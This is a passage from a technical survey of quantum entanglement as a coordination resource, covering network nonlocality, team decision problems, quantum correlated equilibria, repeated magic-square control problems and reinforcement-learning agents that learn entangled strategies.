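$$|01\rangle, \quad |10\rangle, \quad |\chi_0\rangle = u|00\rangle + v|11\rangle, \quad |\chi_1\rangle = v|00\rangle - u|11\rangle,$$

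where $u^2 + v^2 = 1$ and $u > v > 0$. Renou and colleagues prove that any classical imitation must have a particular structure. Each source must in effect send the same fair bit to both of its agents. An agent reports $\chi_0$ or $\chi_1$ if its two bits are equal and one of the other results if they differ.

Take $u^2 = 0.9$. The quantum statistics require an agent whose bits are both 1 to report $\chi_1$ 90% of the time. It must do so whatever the third source sends, because it does not see that source. When all three sources send 1, each agent therefore deviates from $\chi_1$ 10% of the time, so all three report $\chi_1$ at least 70% of the time. Now consider only the rounds in which every agent reports $\chi_0$ or $\chi_1$. In half of these, all the sources have sent 1, so classical agents all report $\chi_1$ in at least 35% of them. The quantum probability is

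$$\tfrac12\,(u^3 - v^3)^2 \approx 33.8\%.$$

No classical sources can match this. The same argument works whenever $u^2$ is between about 0.785 and 1.

More entanglement is not always better in such networks. Del Santo and Gisin note that if every source emits Bell states and every agent measures in a basis of Bell states, classical sources can reproduce the results.

*The minimal example of quantum network Bell nonlocality* (Don, Bavaresco and colleagues, 2026) gives a triangle example in which each agent outputs a single bit. The target resembles choosing a leader. With probability $v$, exactly one randomly chosen agent outputs 1, and otherwise all three toss fair coins. Classical sources can reach at least $v = 0.5966$. The paper gives a quantum strategy that reaches 0.6245 with only one of the three sources entangled, and proves that classical sources cannot match the target at that value.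 No quantum sources can reach a $v$ above about 0.804, whereas a dealer with shuffled notes for all three agents reaches 1.

Some tasks remain impossible without a common source, even with entanglement. Centeno and colleagues prove that four agents cannot all agree on a fair random bit unless something in their past influences all four, and *A missing causal principle* (2026) extends this to any number of agents. For four agents A, B, C and D without such a common cause, whose individual bits are fair, quantum theory requires

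$$E_{AB} + E_{BC} + E_{CD} \le \tfrac{3\sqrt3}{2} \approx 2.60,$$

where each $E$ is the probability that two agents' bits match minus the probability that they differ. Perfect agreement would give 3. No-signalling and the independence of separate sources are not enough to rule this out, so the limit comes from quantum theory itself.

*Experimental genuine quantum nonlocality in the triangle network* (2024) reports strong laboratory evidence for the effect. This evidence depends on the sources being independent and the rounds not influencing one another. Del Santo and Gisin point out that agents who remember earlier rounds and have coordinated slightly beforehand can imitate a common source. Network advantages therefore hold over classical agents who share random numbers only in pairs, and would disappear if all three agents shared a single random list.

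## Which decision problems gain, and must the agents share a goal?

Many problems with outside inputs gain nothing from entanglement. For a team, the gain depends on the payoffs and on how much each agent knows. If the agents have different goals, each must also be willing to follow its part of the strategy.

### Two agents estimating a hidden bit

Deshpande and Kulkarni study two agents who estimate a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent gets a noisy reading of the bit, and the errors in the two readings are independent. Each then answers 0 or 1 without seeing the other's reading or answer. The team's estimate is the XOR of the two answers, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The team earns 1 for correctly estimating a 0, $\chi$ for correctly estimating a 1, and nothing for a wrong estimate.

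Suppose $\chi = 3$ and each reading is right 80% of the time. If the agents could pool their readings, they would estimate 0 only when both readings were 0. Conflicting readings cancel out, so the agents would then estimate 1 because its stakes are higher. This rule earns 1.76 on average.

Without communication, classical agents do best if one reports its reading and the other always answers 0. The estimate is then right 80% of the time, for an average payoff of $0.8 \times \tfrac12(1+3) = 1.6$. If both reported their readings, the XOR would show only whether the readings agreed, which says nothing about the hidden bit. Deshpande and Kulkarni prove that the best classical plan never needs more than one reading. If the better reading is right with probability $\lambda$, the best classical payoff is

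$$\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\;\; \tfrac{\chi}{2},\;\; \tfrac{\lambda(1+\chi)}{2}\Big\}.$$

The first two values come from always estimating 0 or always estimating 1.

With a Bell state, both readings can contribute. One agent measures at 0° if it reads 0 and at −30° if it reads 1. The other measures at 30° if it reads 0 and at 60° if it reads 1. Their answers match 75% of the time when both read 0, 25% of the time when the readings differ, and never when both read 1. This strategy, which is equivalent to Deshpande and Kulkarni's, earns 1.615. The best choice of angles raises the payoff to about 1.631, a gain of 1.9% over the classical maximum.

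### When the gain disappears

The estimation problem is a CHSH game in which some input pairs matter more than others. For readings $x$ and $y$, let

$$c_{xy} = P(x,y,\text{bit}=0) - \chi\, P(x,y,\text{bit}=1).$$

This is positive if the pooled readings favour an estimate of 0 and negative if they favour 1. Its size shows how much is at stake. With $E_{xy}$ again the probability that the answers match minus the probability that they differ, the expected payoff is

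$$\frac{1+\chi}{4} + \frac12 \sum_{x,y} c_{xy}E_{xy}.$$

If an even number of the four $c_{xy}$ are negative, a fixed plan can give the right estimate for every pair of readings, so entanglement gives no advantage. If an odd number are negative, any fixed plan must get at least one pair wrong, and the best plan gets only the pair with the smallest $|c_{xy}|$ wrong.

Entangled agents can produce exactly those correlations that are inner products of unit vectors, $E_{xy} = a_x \cdot b_y$. For given $a_0$ and $a_1$, the best $b_y$ points in the direction of $c_{0y}a_0 + c_{1y}a_1$, so the sum in the payoff becomes

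$$|c_{00}a_0 + c_{10}a_1| + |c_{01}a_0 + c_{11}a_1|.$$

With an odd number of negative weights, turning $a_1$ away from $a_0$ lengthens one of these vectors and shortens the other. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ lie along the same line, a fixed plan does equally well. Another angle does better exactly when the reciprocal of the smallest $|c_{xy}|$ is less than the sum of the other three reciprocals. Entanglement therefore doesn't help if one pair of readings has too little weight relative to the others, since a fixed plan can fail on that pair with little loss.

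This test gives numerical values for the cut-offs that Deshpande and Kulkarni plot. With $\chi = 3$ and equally reliable readings, entanglement helps only if each reading is right more than about 68.9% of the time. Below 63.4%, even two readings of 0 do not justify estimating 0, so the team should always estimate 1. Between 63.4% and 68.9%, a Popescu–Rohrlich box would improve the payoff but entanglement would not.

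The agents' readings must also be similar in quality. If $\chi$ is still 3 and one reading is right 65% of the time, entanglement helps only if the other is right between about 71.8% and 77.5% of the time. If the other is right more than 84.8% of the time, it should decide the estimate whatever the first one shows, so even pooling the readings would add nothing.

The stakes matter too. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2023), in *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma*, find the exact range for equally informed agents. Let $s = \lambda^2$, $k = (1-\lambda)^2$ and $t = \lambda(1-\lambda)$, and define

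$$r = \frac{s^2+k^2+(s+k)t}{2sk+(s+k)t}.$$

Entanglement helps if and only if $\chi$ lies between $r - \sqrt{r^2-1}$ and $r + \sqrt{r^2-1}$ and is not exactly 1. When each reading is right 80% of the time, $r = 3.25$ and the range is about 0.16 to 6.34. The range for no-signalling behaviours is wider, from 1/16 to 16. The table gives the best average payoffs for readings of this quality:

| Value of correctly estimating a 1 ($\chi$) | Classical | Entangled | Pooled readings |
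|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.208 | 1.280 |
| 3 | 1.600 | 1.631 | 1.760 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.240 |
| 5 | 2.500 | 2.524 | 2.720 |
| 7 | 3.500 | 3.500 | 3.680 |

At $\chi = 1$, conflicting readings favour neither estimate, so the team loses nothing by following one reading. The relative gain from entanglement peaks at about 3.4% when $\chi = 4$ (or, by symmetry, 1/4), where classical agents do equally well by following one reading or ignoring both. Even there, entanglement recovers less than a third of what the team loses by not pooling its readings.

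Larger quantum systems would not extend these ranges. Deshpande and Kulkarni prove that one qubit per agent is enough for the best quantum strategy in any problem with two agents who each have two possible readings and two possible actions.

### The coordination dilemma

In the estimation problem, the agents should match if the hidden bit is 0 and differ if it is 1, but neither knows which case applies. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2023), in the first part of the same work, call this the coordination dilemma and ask whether entanglement can help a team that does not face it.

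They consider problems in which each pair of actions either earns a fixed reward or earns nothing, depending on a hidden bit. There are four pairs of actions and two values of the bit, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign the rewards. Each assignment defines a class of problems, which differ in the stakes and in what the readings reveal. Only 10 of the 256 classes contain any problem in which entanglement helps, and they are all relabelled versions of two patterns:

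- **Full dilemma:** both matching pairs earn the reward for one value of the bit, and both differing pairs earn it for the other.
- **Half dilemma:** only one of the matching pairs earns a reward, while both differing pairs still do.

Many of the other classes are easy to rule out. If some pair of actions earns the reward for both values of the bit, the agents should always play it.

Others need more thought. Suppose the team's estimate is 0 only if both agents answer 0, so that it is the OR of their answers instead of the XOR. The payoff then depends only on how often both answer 0 for each pair of readings. A relabelled Popescu–Rohrlich box can make this happen half the time for three of the four pairs, say all except (1,1), but so can a shared coin that chooses between two plans:

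- Alice answers 0 only if she reads 0, and Bob always answers 0. This covers (0,0) and (0,1).
- Alice answers 0 only if she reads 1, and Bob answers 0 only if he reads 0. This covers (1,0).

The same method works for the other versions of the box. No-signalling behaviours and entanglement therefore offer no improvement. Changing how the team combines its answers can remove the quantum advantage even if the agents' information stays the same.

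Deshpande and Kulkarni also give an example of the half dilemma. The hidden bit is 0 exactly when both readings are 1, which happens 40% of the time, and the other three pairs of readings are equally likely. The team earns 1 if the hidden bit is 0 and both agents play 0, and 2 if the hidden bit is 1 and their actions differ. In the best classical plan, the agents ignore their readings and always play different actions, which earns 1.2 on average. With entanglement, they can average at least 1.22.

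*Coordination Games With Quantum Information* (Kargin, 2018) gives a broader condition. If the agents' private inputs are independent and the payoff depends on only one of them, entanglement cannot improve the team's payoff. Suppose the payoff depends on Alice's input. By no-signalling, her input does not affect the probabilities of Bob's actions. The agents can therefore draw Bob's action beforehand and tell Alice the result. She then chooses her own action with the same conditional probabilities as in the quantum strategy.

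A gain therefore requires a payoff that depends on both inputs, but this is not sufficient. Suppose the referee in the CHSH game gives each player an input of 1 only a quarter of the time. The winning condition still depends on both inputs, but the players can win 15 times out of 16 by always answering 0, and by the reciprocal test, entanglement cannot improve on this.

### Advice that selfish players will follow

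When players have different goals, a joint strategy must also be an equilibrium. Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium, from 1974, applies this requirement to shared randomness. A mediator draws a pair of actions $(a,b)$ from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. For Alice, this means that

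$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,\big[u_A(a,b) - u_A(a',b)\big] \ge 0$$

for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$, where $u_A$ is her payoff.

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, are heading towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. The mediator chooses with equal probability between "both swerve", "only Alice swerves" and "only Bob swerves". If Alice is advised to go straight, she knows that Bob will swerve, so she obeys. If she is advised to swerve, Bob is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives her 4 on average and going straight gives her 3.5, so she obeys. Each player gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

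This advice has to be private. If Alice heard that both players had been told to swerve, she would go straight. In a team problem, the mediator could announce everyone's advice, because no member wants to exploit it. *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals* makes this point about a game with the same structure as the two-trader, three-asset problem.

The drivers have no private information about the game, so they play a game of complete information, the kind Alan Deckelbaum considered in a 2011 paper on quantum correlated equilibria. In such games, entanglement cannot produce a new equilibrium distribution. After measuring its qubit, a player can always play a different action from the one its result recommends. If no player gains by doing this, the distribution of results satisfies Aumann's inequalities, and a classical mediator could produce it too.

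Entanglement can even undermine an equilibrium. Suppose the drivers use the pure state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(|00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle\big),$$

where 0 means "swerve" and 1 means "go straight". If both measure in the standard basis, they get the mediator's distribution. But Alice can learn more about Bob's action by measuring in another basis, which raises her average payoff from 5 to about 5.14. A mediator who sends ordinary notes leaves no such opening. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *On characterizing quantum correlated equilibria*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a shared state to leave no player with a profitable deviation of this kind.

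In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called its type. Brunner and Linden (2012), in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory*, show that such a game has the form of a Bell test, with types as inputs and actions as outputs. In these games, quantum advice can produce behaviours that classical advice cannot, but only if the classical signals are independent of the game's chance moves, a condition Adam Brandenburger identified in 2010. Types are chance moves, so a mediator who knew them could give each player classical advice that reproduced any quantum behaviour.

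### A game with conflicting interests

Pappa and colleagues combined the CHSH game with a conflict over which outcome is better, in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games* (2014). Alice and Bob each have type 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. As in the CHSH game, they need to differ if both types are 1 and match otherwise. But when they need to match, Alice prefers both to play 0 and Bob prefers both to play 1:

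| Actions (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs if at least one type is 0 | Payoffs if both types are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Alice 1, Bob ½ | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | Alice ½, Bob 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0, 0 | ¾, ¾ |

Each win gives the two players a combined payoff of 1.5, however it is split. With classical advice they win at most three quarters of the time, so their combined payoff is at most 1.125 on average. In one equilibrium, Alice always plays 0 and Bob plays his type, which gives Alice an average of 0.6875 and Bob 0.4375. A mirror-image equilibrium reverses these payoffs. If the players use a shared fair coin to choose between the two, each gets 0.5625 on average. The result is still a correlated equilibrium because, as *Nonlocal correlations* (2016) notes, any mixture of correlated equilibria is one.

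If the players use the Bell state and the CHSH measurements, they win about 85.4% of the time. Each player's result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they share the benefit equally. Each gets 0.640, for a joint payoff of 1.28.

If Bob keeps to his prescribed measurements, Alice's prescribed measurement gives her the highest possible payoff for each of her types. She prefers action 0, but if she measured in a way that favoured it, she would lose more from failed coordination than she would gain from playing 0 more often. Bob likewise has no better measurement if Alice keeps to hers, so the quantum strategy is an equilibrium.

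Both players therefore get more than in the fair classical equilibrium, but Alice gets less than the 0.6875 she receives in the classical equilibrium that favours her, so she would choose that equilibrium over the entangled one if she could. *Nonlocal correlations* raises the question of whether quantum advice can also beat such unfair equilibria. *Strong Quantum Solutions in Conflicting Interest Bayesian Games* (2017) shows that it can, in a class of asymmetric games. For some payoff values, each player gets more in a quantum equilibrium than in any classical correlated equilibrium, even the one that most favours that player.

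Quantum advice can also help three players whose interests conflict. *Three-player conflicting interest games and nonlocality* (Bolonek-Lasoń, 2016) constructs a symmetric game with both fair and unfair equilibria under classical advice. Under quantum advice, only fair equilibria remain, and they have higher payoffs. *Zero-Error Nash Equilibrium* (2025) presents Bayesian games in which players can reach an equilibrium without coordination errors if they share entanglement, but not if they have only classical resources. If noise is below a certain threshold, entangled players still make fewer errors than any classical strategy allows.

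### How a separable state can help selfish players

Wang, Scarpa and Winter hold that separable quantum states can help players in Bayesian games, even though shared random numbers can produce every joint behaviour that a separable state can. They can help because a player with classical advice can read all of it, including the part meant for its other types, and may use what it learns to deviate.

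Suppose Bob chooses two bits, and Alice's type tells her which of them to guess. If she guesses correctly, both players earn 1. She may instead bet on whether Bob's two bits are equal. A correct bet earns her 1.5 and Bob nothing.

A mediator can draw two random bits, tell Bob to play them, and send Alice a qubit in the state $\cos\theta\,|0\rangle + \sin\theta\,|1\rangle$, where $\theta$ is 22.5° for bits 00, −22.5° for 01, 67.5° for 10 and 112.5° for 11. Alice measures in the standard basis to guess the first bit or in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis to guess the second. Either guess is right about 85.4% of the time. But she can't learn anything from any measurement about whether the bits are equal, so a bet is worth only 0.75 to her. She therefore guesses, and each player earns 0.854.

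Classical advice cannot hide this information. If it lets Alice guess either bit correctly with probability $p$, she can make both guesses privately and compare them. Her comparison is right whenever both guesses are, which happens with probability at least $2p-1$. A bet is then worth at least $1.5(2p-1)$, which exceeds $p$ when $p$ is above 0.75. In that case she would bet, so Bob can earn at most 0.75 with classical advice.

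The state is separable but has discord, because Alice's four possible qubit states are not mutually orthogonal. A team would not need the qubit, because its members would have no reason to exploit the extra information in classical advice.

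## What changes when agents act repeatedly, remember and learn?

Agents who act repeatedly can remember what they have seen, and memory sometimes makes entanglement unnecessary. If an agent can infer from its own history what its partner is observing now, the two can coordinate as though they were communicating. Memory cannot replace entanglement when every round brings new uncertainty. Repeated versions of the magic square game illustrate both cases.

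### The magic square game

A referee picks a row and a column of a 3-by-3 grid at random, then tells Alice the row and Bob the column. Alice writes +1 or −1 in each cell of her row, and Bob does the same in his column. Alice's three numbers must multiply to +1 and Bob's to −1. They win if they wrote the same number in the cell where the row and column cross.

A fixed plan for Alice is a full grid in which every row multiplies to +1, so all nine numbers multiply to +1. Bob's plan is a grid in which every column multiplies to −1, so his nine numbers multiply to −1. The two grids must differ in at least one cell, and Alice and Bob lose if the referee picks that cell. Shared randomness only mixes fixed plans, so the classical value is at most 8/9. They can reach 8/9 if both write +1 throughout the first two rows, and in the third row Alice writes −1, −1, +1 while Bob always writes −1.

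With two Bell states, they can win every time. Each holds one qubit from each pair and makes the measurements listed for the assigned row or column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $I \otimes Z$ | $Z \otimes I$ | $Z \otimes Z$ |
| Row 2 | $X \otimes I$ | $I \otimes X$ | $X \otimes X$ |
| Row 3 | $-X \otimes Z$ | $-Z \otimes X$ | $Y \otimes Y$ |

The first factor acts on the agent's first qubit and the second factor on its other qubit. $Z$ is a measurement in the standard basis, with 0 recorded as +1 and 1 as −1. $X$ is the same kind of measurement in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis, and $Y$ in a third basis. $I$ means the qubit is not measured. Measuring $Z \otimes Z$ gives the product of the two qubits' $Z$ results without revealing either one, and a minus sign in front flips the sign of the result.

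The three matrices in any row or column commute, so an agent can obtain all three results in one round. Each row multiplies to $I$, so Alice's numbers always multiply to +1. Each column multiplies to $-I$, which gives Bob −1. For the third column, for example,

$$(Z \otimes Z)(X \otimes X)(Y \otimes Y) = (ZXY) \otimes (ZXY) = (iI) \otimes (iI) = -I.$$

If Alice measures $M$ and Bob measures $N$ on two Bell states, the product of their results averages $\tfrac14\mathrm{tr}(MN^T)$, where $N^T$ is $N$ with its rows and columns swapped. They measure the same matrix in the shared cell. Each of the nine matrices is symmetric and squares to the identity, so the average is 1 and their results always agree.

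As in the CHSH game, the strategy depends on incompatible measurements, because some entries, such as $Z \otimes I$ and $X \otimes I$, do not commute.

### A repeated game in which memory does not help

*Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2024) turns the magic square into a control problem that never ends. At every step, the system is in one of the nine cells. Alice sees the cell's row and Bob sees its column. They fill in their numbers and earn +1 if they agree in the shared cell or −1 if they differ. They try to maximize their long-run average reward. Both remember everything they have observed, and they receive new shared random numbers at every step.

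The next cell may depend in any way on the current cell and on what the agents wrote, as long as each of the nine cells has a probability greater than $\delta$ of coming next, whatever has happened before. Here $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/9 that sets a minimum on how unpredictable the system is.

To bound what classical agents can earn, Anantharam makes their task easier by letting each of them see all the other's past observations. Both then know the same history before each step. Given that history and the shared random numbers, Alice's plan for the step is a grid of numbers and Bob's is another. The grids differ in at least one cell, and the system enters that cell with probability at least $\delta$. The expected reward is therefore at most

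$$(1-\delta) \times 1 + \delta \times (-1) = 1 - 2\delta.$$

This holds at every step after the first, so the long-run average cannot exceed $1-2\delta$ either. Agents who share two fresh Bell states at each step can ignore the past, play the magic square strategy and earn 1 every time.

If all nine cells are always about equally likely, $\delta$ is close to 1/9 and the classical limit is close to 7/9, which is the average reward for winning eight rounds out of nine. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.98. The proof also covers agents whose messages to each other arrive one step late, so slow communication would not close the gap.

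### A repeated game in which memory replaces entanglement

In Anantharam's second example, the rewards are the same but the system moves through the cells in a fixed cycle, whatever the agents do:

$$(1,1) \to (1,2) \to (2,3) \to (2,2) \to (3,3) \to (3,1) \to (1,3) \to (2,1) \to (3,2) \to (1,1)$$

The first number in each pair is the row, which Alice sees, and the second is the column, which Bob sees. If Alice sees row 1 and then row 2, the system could be at (2,3) or (2,1). She can tell which from the row before those two, because the sequence 1, 1, 2 leads only to (2,3) and the sequence 3, 1, 2 leads only to (2,1). Every run of three rows occurs at just one place in the cycle, and so does every run of three columns.

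After two steps, both agents therefore know the exact cell. Each writes +1 there and fills the other two cells to get the required product. They earn 1, the maximum, at every later step. In a single round starting from a random cell, classical agents average at most 7/9 and entangled agents average 1, but this difference disappears from the long-run average.

The agents can win without knowing the exact cell. If Alice always writes +1 in all three cells, Bob needs a single −1, which he can put in any row he knows is not hers. After two observations, he has narrowed her row down to at most two possibilities, so they win every round from the second one on. In the first control problem, he can never rule out a row.

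In an intermediate case, the system follows the cycle but has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random cell instead. Each cell has a probability of at least 0.1/9, or about 0.011, at every step, so classical agents can average at most about 0.978. Entanglement still adds at least 0.022 per step.

When agents remember past rounds, the benefit of sharing a quantum system depends on how well an agent's own history predicts its partner's current observation. Brandenburger and La Mura proved that entangled signals add nothing for a team with perfect recall. In the cycle, the agents soon come close to that condition, because each can work out everything the other has seen. Anyone who claims a quantum advantage in a repeated task should therefore allow the classical agents to use their memories.

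Finding the best strategy is hard for most problems of this kind. Alice's best action depends on what she believes Bob has observed, on what she believes he believes about her observations, and so on without end. Anantharam knows of no broadly applicable way around this. One alternative is to let agents learn strategies by trial and error.

### Agents that learn

The usual model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state. Each agent gets its own observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and all the agents receive the same reward $r_t$. They try to maximise

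$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Anantharam's problems have the same form but use a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each history $h_i$ of its own observations and actions.

In reinforcement learning, a computer adjusts the parameters of a policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this for several agents at once. The agents often train with information they will not have later, when they act separately.

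All the learning experiments described below simulated entangled systems on ordinary computers, so they test whether agents can find good quantum strategies, not whether real devices can carry them out.

*How to Teach AI to Play Bell Non-Local Games* (2019) was an early use of reinforcement learning to search for quantum set-ups that beat classical limits. In *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery*, Kerenidis and Cherrat (2025) trained agents only on the rewards from simulated games. The agents reached Tsirelson's bound in the CHSH game and learned optimal strategies for a game with conflicting interests.

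### Learning which measurement to make

Gardiner and colleagues train agents to use entanglement while they act. An ordinary learning agent's neural network produces one number $z_j$ for each action. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which are always positive and add up to 1. An agent with a qubit must instead choose a measurement, which is a list of positive semidefinite matrices that add up to the identity, and a neural network's outputs will not meet these conditions unless its design enforces them.

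QuantumSoftmax is the step that does this. It takes any square complex matrices $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, one for each outcome, and computes

$$R_j = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Z_j + Z_j^\dagger}{2}\Big), \qquad S = \sum_j R_j, \qquad M_j = S^{-1/2} R_j\, S^{-1/2}.$$

Here $Z_j^\dagger$ is $Z_j$ with its rows and columns swapped and every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Their average has real eigenvalues, and the exponential makes them positive. The factors of $S^{-1/2}$ then rescale the matrices so that they add up to the identity. If the matrices are 1-by-1 and real, this is ordinary softmax.

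QuantumSoftmax is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the network would affect the measurement. It cannot exactly produce measurements in a basis, because all its output matrices have strictly positive eigenvalues, but it can get as close as desired.

Gardiner and colleagues also divide the joint policy into a coordinator $q$ and one actor $\pi_i$ for each agent:

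$$\pi(a|h) = \sum_x q(x|h) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i|x_i, h_i).$$

The coordinator gives each agent a piece of advice $x_i$, and the actor combines this advice with the agent's history to choose an action. The form of $q$ determines which resource the agents have. If $q$ does not depend on the histories, the advice is shared randomness. For entangled agents, it has the form

$$q(x|h) = \mathrm{tr}\Big[\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(x_i|h_i)\Big],$$

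so the advice is the result of a measurement that each agent chooses on the basis of its own history. The same training method can therefore produce classical or entangled agents. The entanglement links only actions taken at the same step, although agents could in principle also share it across different steps.

Dahia and Szabo (2026) object in *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this design is "quasi-centralised" because the agents rely on a shared coordinator when they act. The formula for entangled agents does not support this objection. Each $M_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s history, so each agent can measure its own qubit and read its own advice. A computer has to calculate the joint probabilities during training, but the trained agents do not need that calculation. Dahia and Szabo's simulation also calculates joint probabilities from the full quantum state.

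### Games learned and scores

Gardiner and colleagues tested their method on the CHSH game and three others. In the GHZ game, a referee sends one bit to each of three players, and the three bits together are 000, 011, 101 or 110. The players win if their answers add up to an even number for 000 and an odd number otherwise. Players who follow a fixed plan lose in at least one of the four cases, for the same parity reason as in the CHSH game, but players who share a GHZ state can always win.

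The other two are rendezvous games. Two players start at random corners of a tetrahedron or a cube, and neither knows where the other is. Each moves along one edge, and they win if they end up at the same corner. On the tetrahedron, a good plan is for each player to move to corner 1, or to corner 2 if they start at corner 1. The players then meet for 10 of the 16 possible pairs of starting corners.

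For each game, Gardiner and colleagues trained 30 sets of agents from different random starting points. The last column shows how much of the possible gain over the classical limit the least successful of the 30 achieved:

| Game | Classical limit | Upper limit with entanglement | Share of possible gain in worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.750 | 0.854 | 99.9% |
| GHZ | 0.750 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Rendezvous on a tetrahedron | 0.625 | 0.645 | 84.3% |
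| Rendezvous on a cube | 0.3125 | 0.3225 | 40.9% |

The classical limits allow shared randomness, so every run showed a quantum advantage in the strict sense. But on the cube, the worst run won only about 31.7% of the time, against 31.25% for the best classical plan. The upper limits for the rendezvous games come from the NPA hierarchy and may be higher than any real strategy can reach.

These runs included an extra reward for unpredictable behaviour, called entropy regularisation. Without it, every game had at least one run out of 30 that failed to beat the classical limit. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that training can get stuck at the best classical strategies, which are deterministic, and that the extra reward pushes agents away from them.

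### Routing jobs to two servers

Gardiner and colleagues also apply their method to a repeated task, a routing problem from *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (Ferreira da Silva and Wehner, 2026). Jobs arrive in pairs, one at each of two routers. Each router sees only the length of its own job and must immediately send it to one of two servers. When a server has no jobs, it works on a background task, and it gets more done per hour the longer it goes without interruption. Sending a pair to different servers reduces waiting but interrupts background work more often.

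In the case that Ferreira da Silva and Wehner analyse, the average job takes one unit of time and 0.8 pairs arrive per unit. Splitting a pair with lengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ then reduces expected waiting by

$$w = 2x_1x_2 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2).$$

Two jobs of length 2 give a benefit of 9, while two jobs of length 0.5 give 0.75. The amount of splitting fixes the background output. For a given amount, the routers should therefore split the pairs with the largest $w$. But $w$ depends on both lengths, and neither router knows the length of the other's job.

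This routing problem is a nonlocal game in which each router's input is the length of its job and its answer is a server. The best fixed plan gives each router a cut-off length, and shared randomness can mix such plans. Entangled routers instead each choose a measurement angle based on the length of their job. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner certify that entanglement gives an advantage when the routers split 7.5% to 32.5% of pairs.

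Entanglement saves the most time when the routers split about 20% of pairs. It then removes 0.073 units of waiting, about 21% of the extra waiting caused by the routers' inability to communicate. The saving is less than 2% of the total wait, because jobs would wait 4 units on average even if the routers split every pair.

Gardiner and colleagues trained simulated routers on this task without giving them the queueing formulas. The training objective was to maximise background output while keeping waits below a set limit. For most levels of background output, the learned strategies produced shorter waits than the theoretical best for routers with shared randomness.

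In this comparison, neither the classical nor the entangled routers are allowed to remember past jobs or use the time since the last arrival. Real routers could measure that time, and after a long gap both would know that the queues were probably short. Gardiner and colleagues leave open whether the quantum advantage would survive if routers used such information. Memory cannot remove the advantage in the way it does in Anantharam's cycle, because job lengths are independent and a router can therefore learn nothing from past jobs about the other router's current job. But memory could improve the classical routers' decisions in other ways.

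The routers must also treat the two servers alike. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner argue that this rule does not reduce performance, whereas Gardiner and colleagues say it excludes strategies that might be best in some settings. A simple case supports Gardiner and colleagues. If traffic is light enough for one server to handle every job, the routers can send everything there and leave the other server to work on the background task without interruption. Neither router needs to know about the other's job to do this.

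### Testing learners against a proven limit

Dahia and Szabo point out that many studies of quantum learning agents use tasks with no known classical limit. If the quantum agents do better in such a task, the reason could be entanglement, or it could be that the classical agents had a poor network or learned badly. They therefore start with the CHSH game, where the classical limit on the winning probability is 0.75, and compare classical agents with quantum agents that either share a Bell state or have unentangled qubits.

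Over ten training runs, the classical agents and the quantum agents without entanglement ended at or just below 0.75. Agents with any of the four Bell states consistently exceeded 0.75 and approached 0.854. The 0.75 limit also applies to classical agents with shared randomness, so the result holds even though the trained classical agents had only private randomness. The unentangled agents used the same kind of quantum circuit as the entangled ones, so the circuit alone cannot explain the gain.

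Dahia and Szabo's explanation of the gain is less convincing. They attribute it entirely to rounds in which both inputs are 1, where they say no classical strategy can meet the requirement to differ. But if Alice copies her input and Bob always plays 0, their outputs differ whenever both inputs are 1, and they lose only when Alice's input is 1 and Bob's is 0. Classical agents can win for any three of the four input pairs, but not for all four.

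The scores support the same conclusion. The unentangled agents won about 65% of the rounds in which both inputs were 1, so under the 0.75 limit they averaged at most about 78% on the other three input pairs. Entangled agents that scored close to the overall maximum of 85.4% must therefore have done better on those pairs too.

The study's other two tasks are grid worlds with several moves, and neither has a proven classical limit. In CoopNav, two to four agents try to reach a goal without colliding. Quantum agents without entanglement succeeded about 85% of the time and classical agents about 40%, while the entangled agents mostly failed. In CoinGame, where agents collect coins and lose points if another agent takes theirs, the classical agents did better than every quantum version.

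Entanglement did not help in CoopNav, as theory predicts. Each agent sees the positions of all the agents and the goal, so none has private information. The best joint strategy is then a fixed rule that each agent can follow on its own, and entanglement cannot improve on it. The success of the unentangled quantum agents shows that their circuits learned this task better than the small classical networks did, which is an advantage in learning rather than in coordination.

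### Entanglement used only in training

*eQMARL* (DeRieux and Saad, 2024) uses entanglement in the critic, a model that helps agents learn by estimating how much reward to expect from the current situation. The critic is needed only during training. The actors, which choose the actions, are separate models and share no entanglement.

To produce an estimate, a central server prepares entangled qubits and sends some to each agent. The agents apply operations that depend on what they observe, then return the qubits, and the server measures them together. The returned qubits encode the agents' observations, so the agents are communicating with the server even though they don't send those observations as ordinary data.

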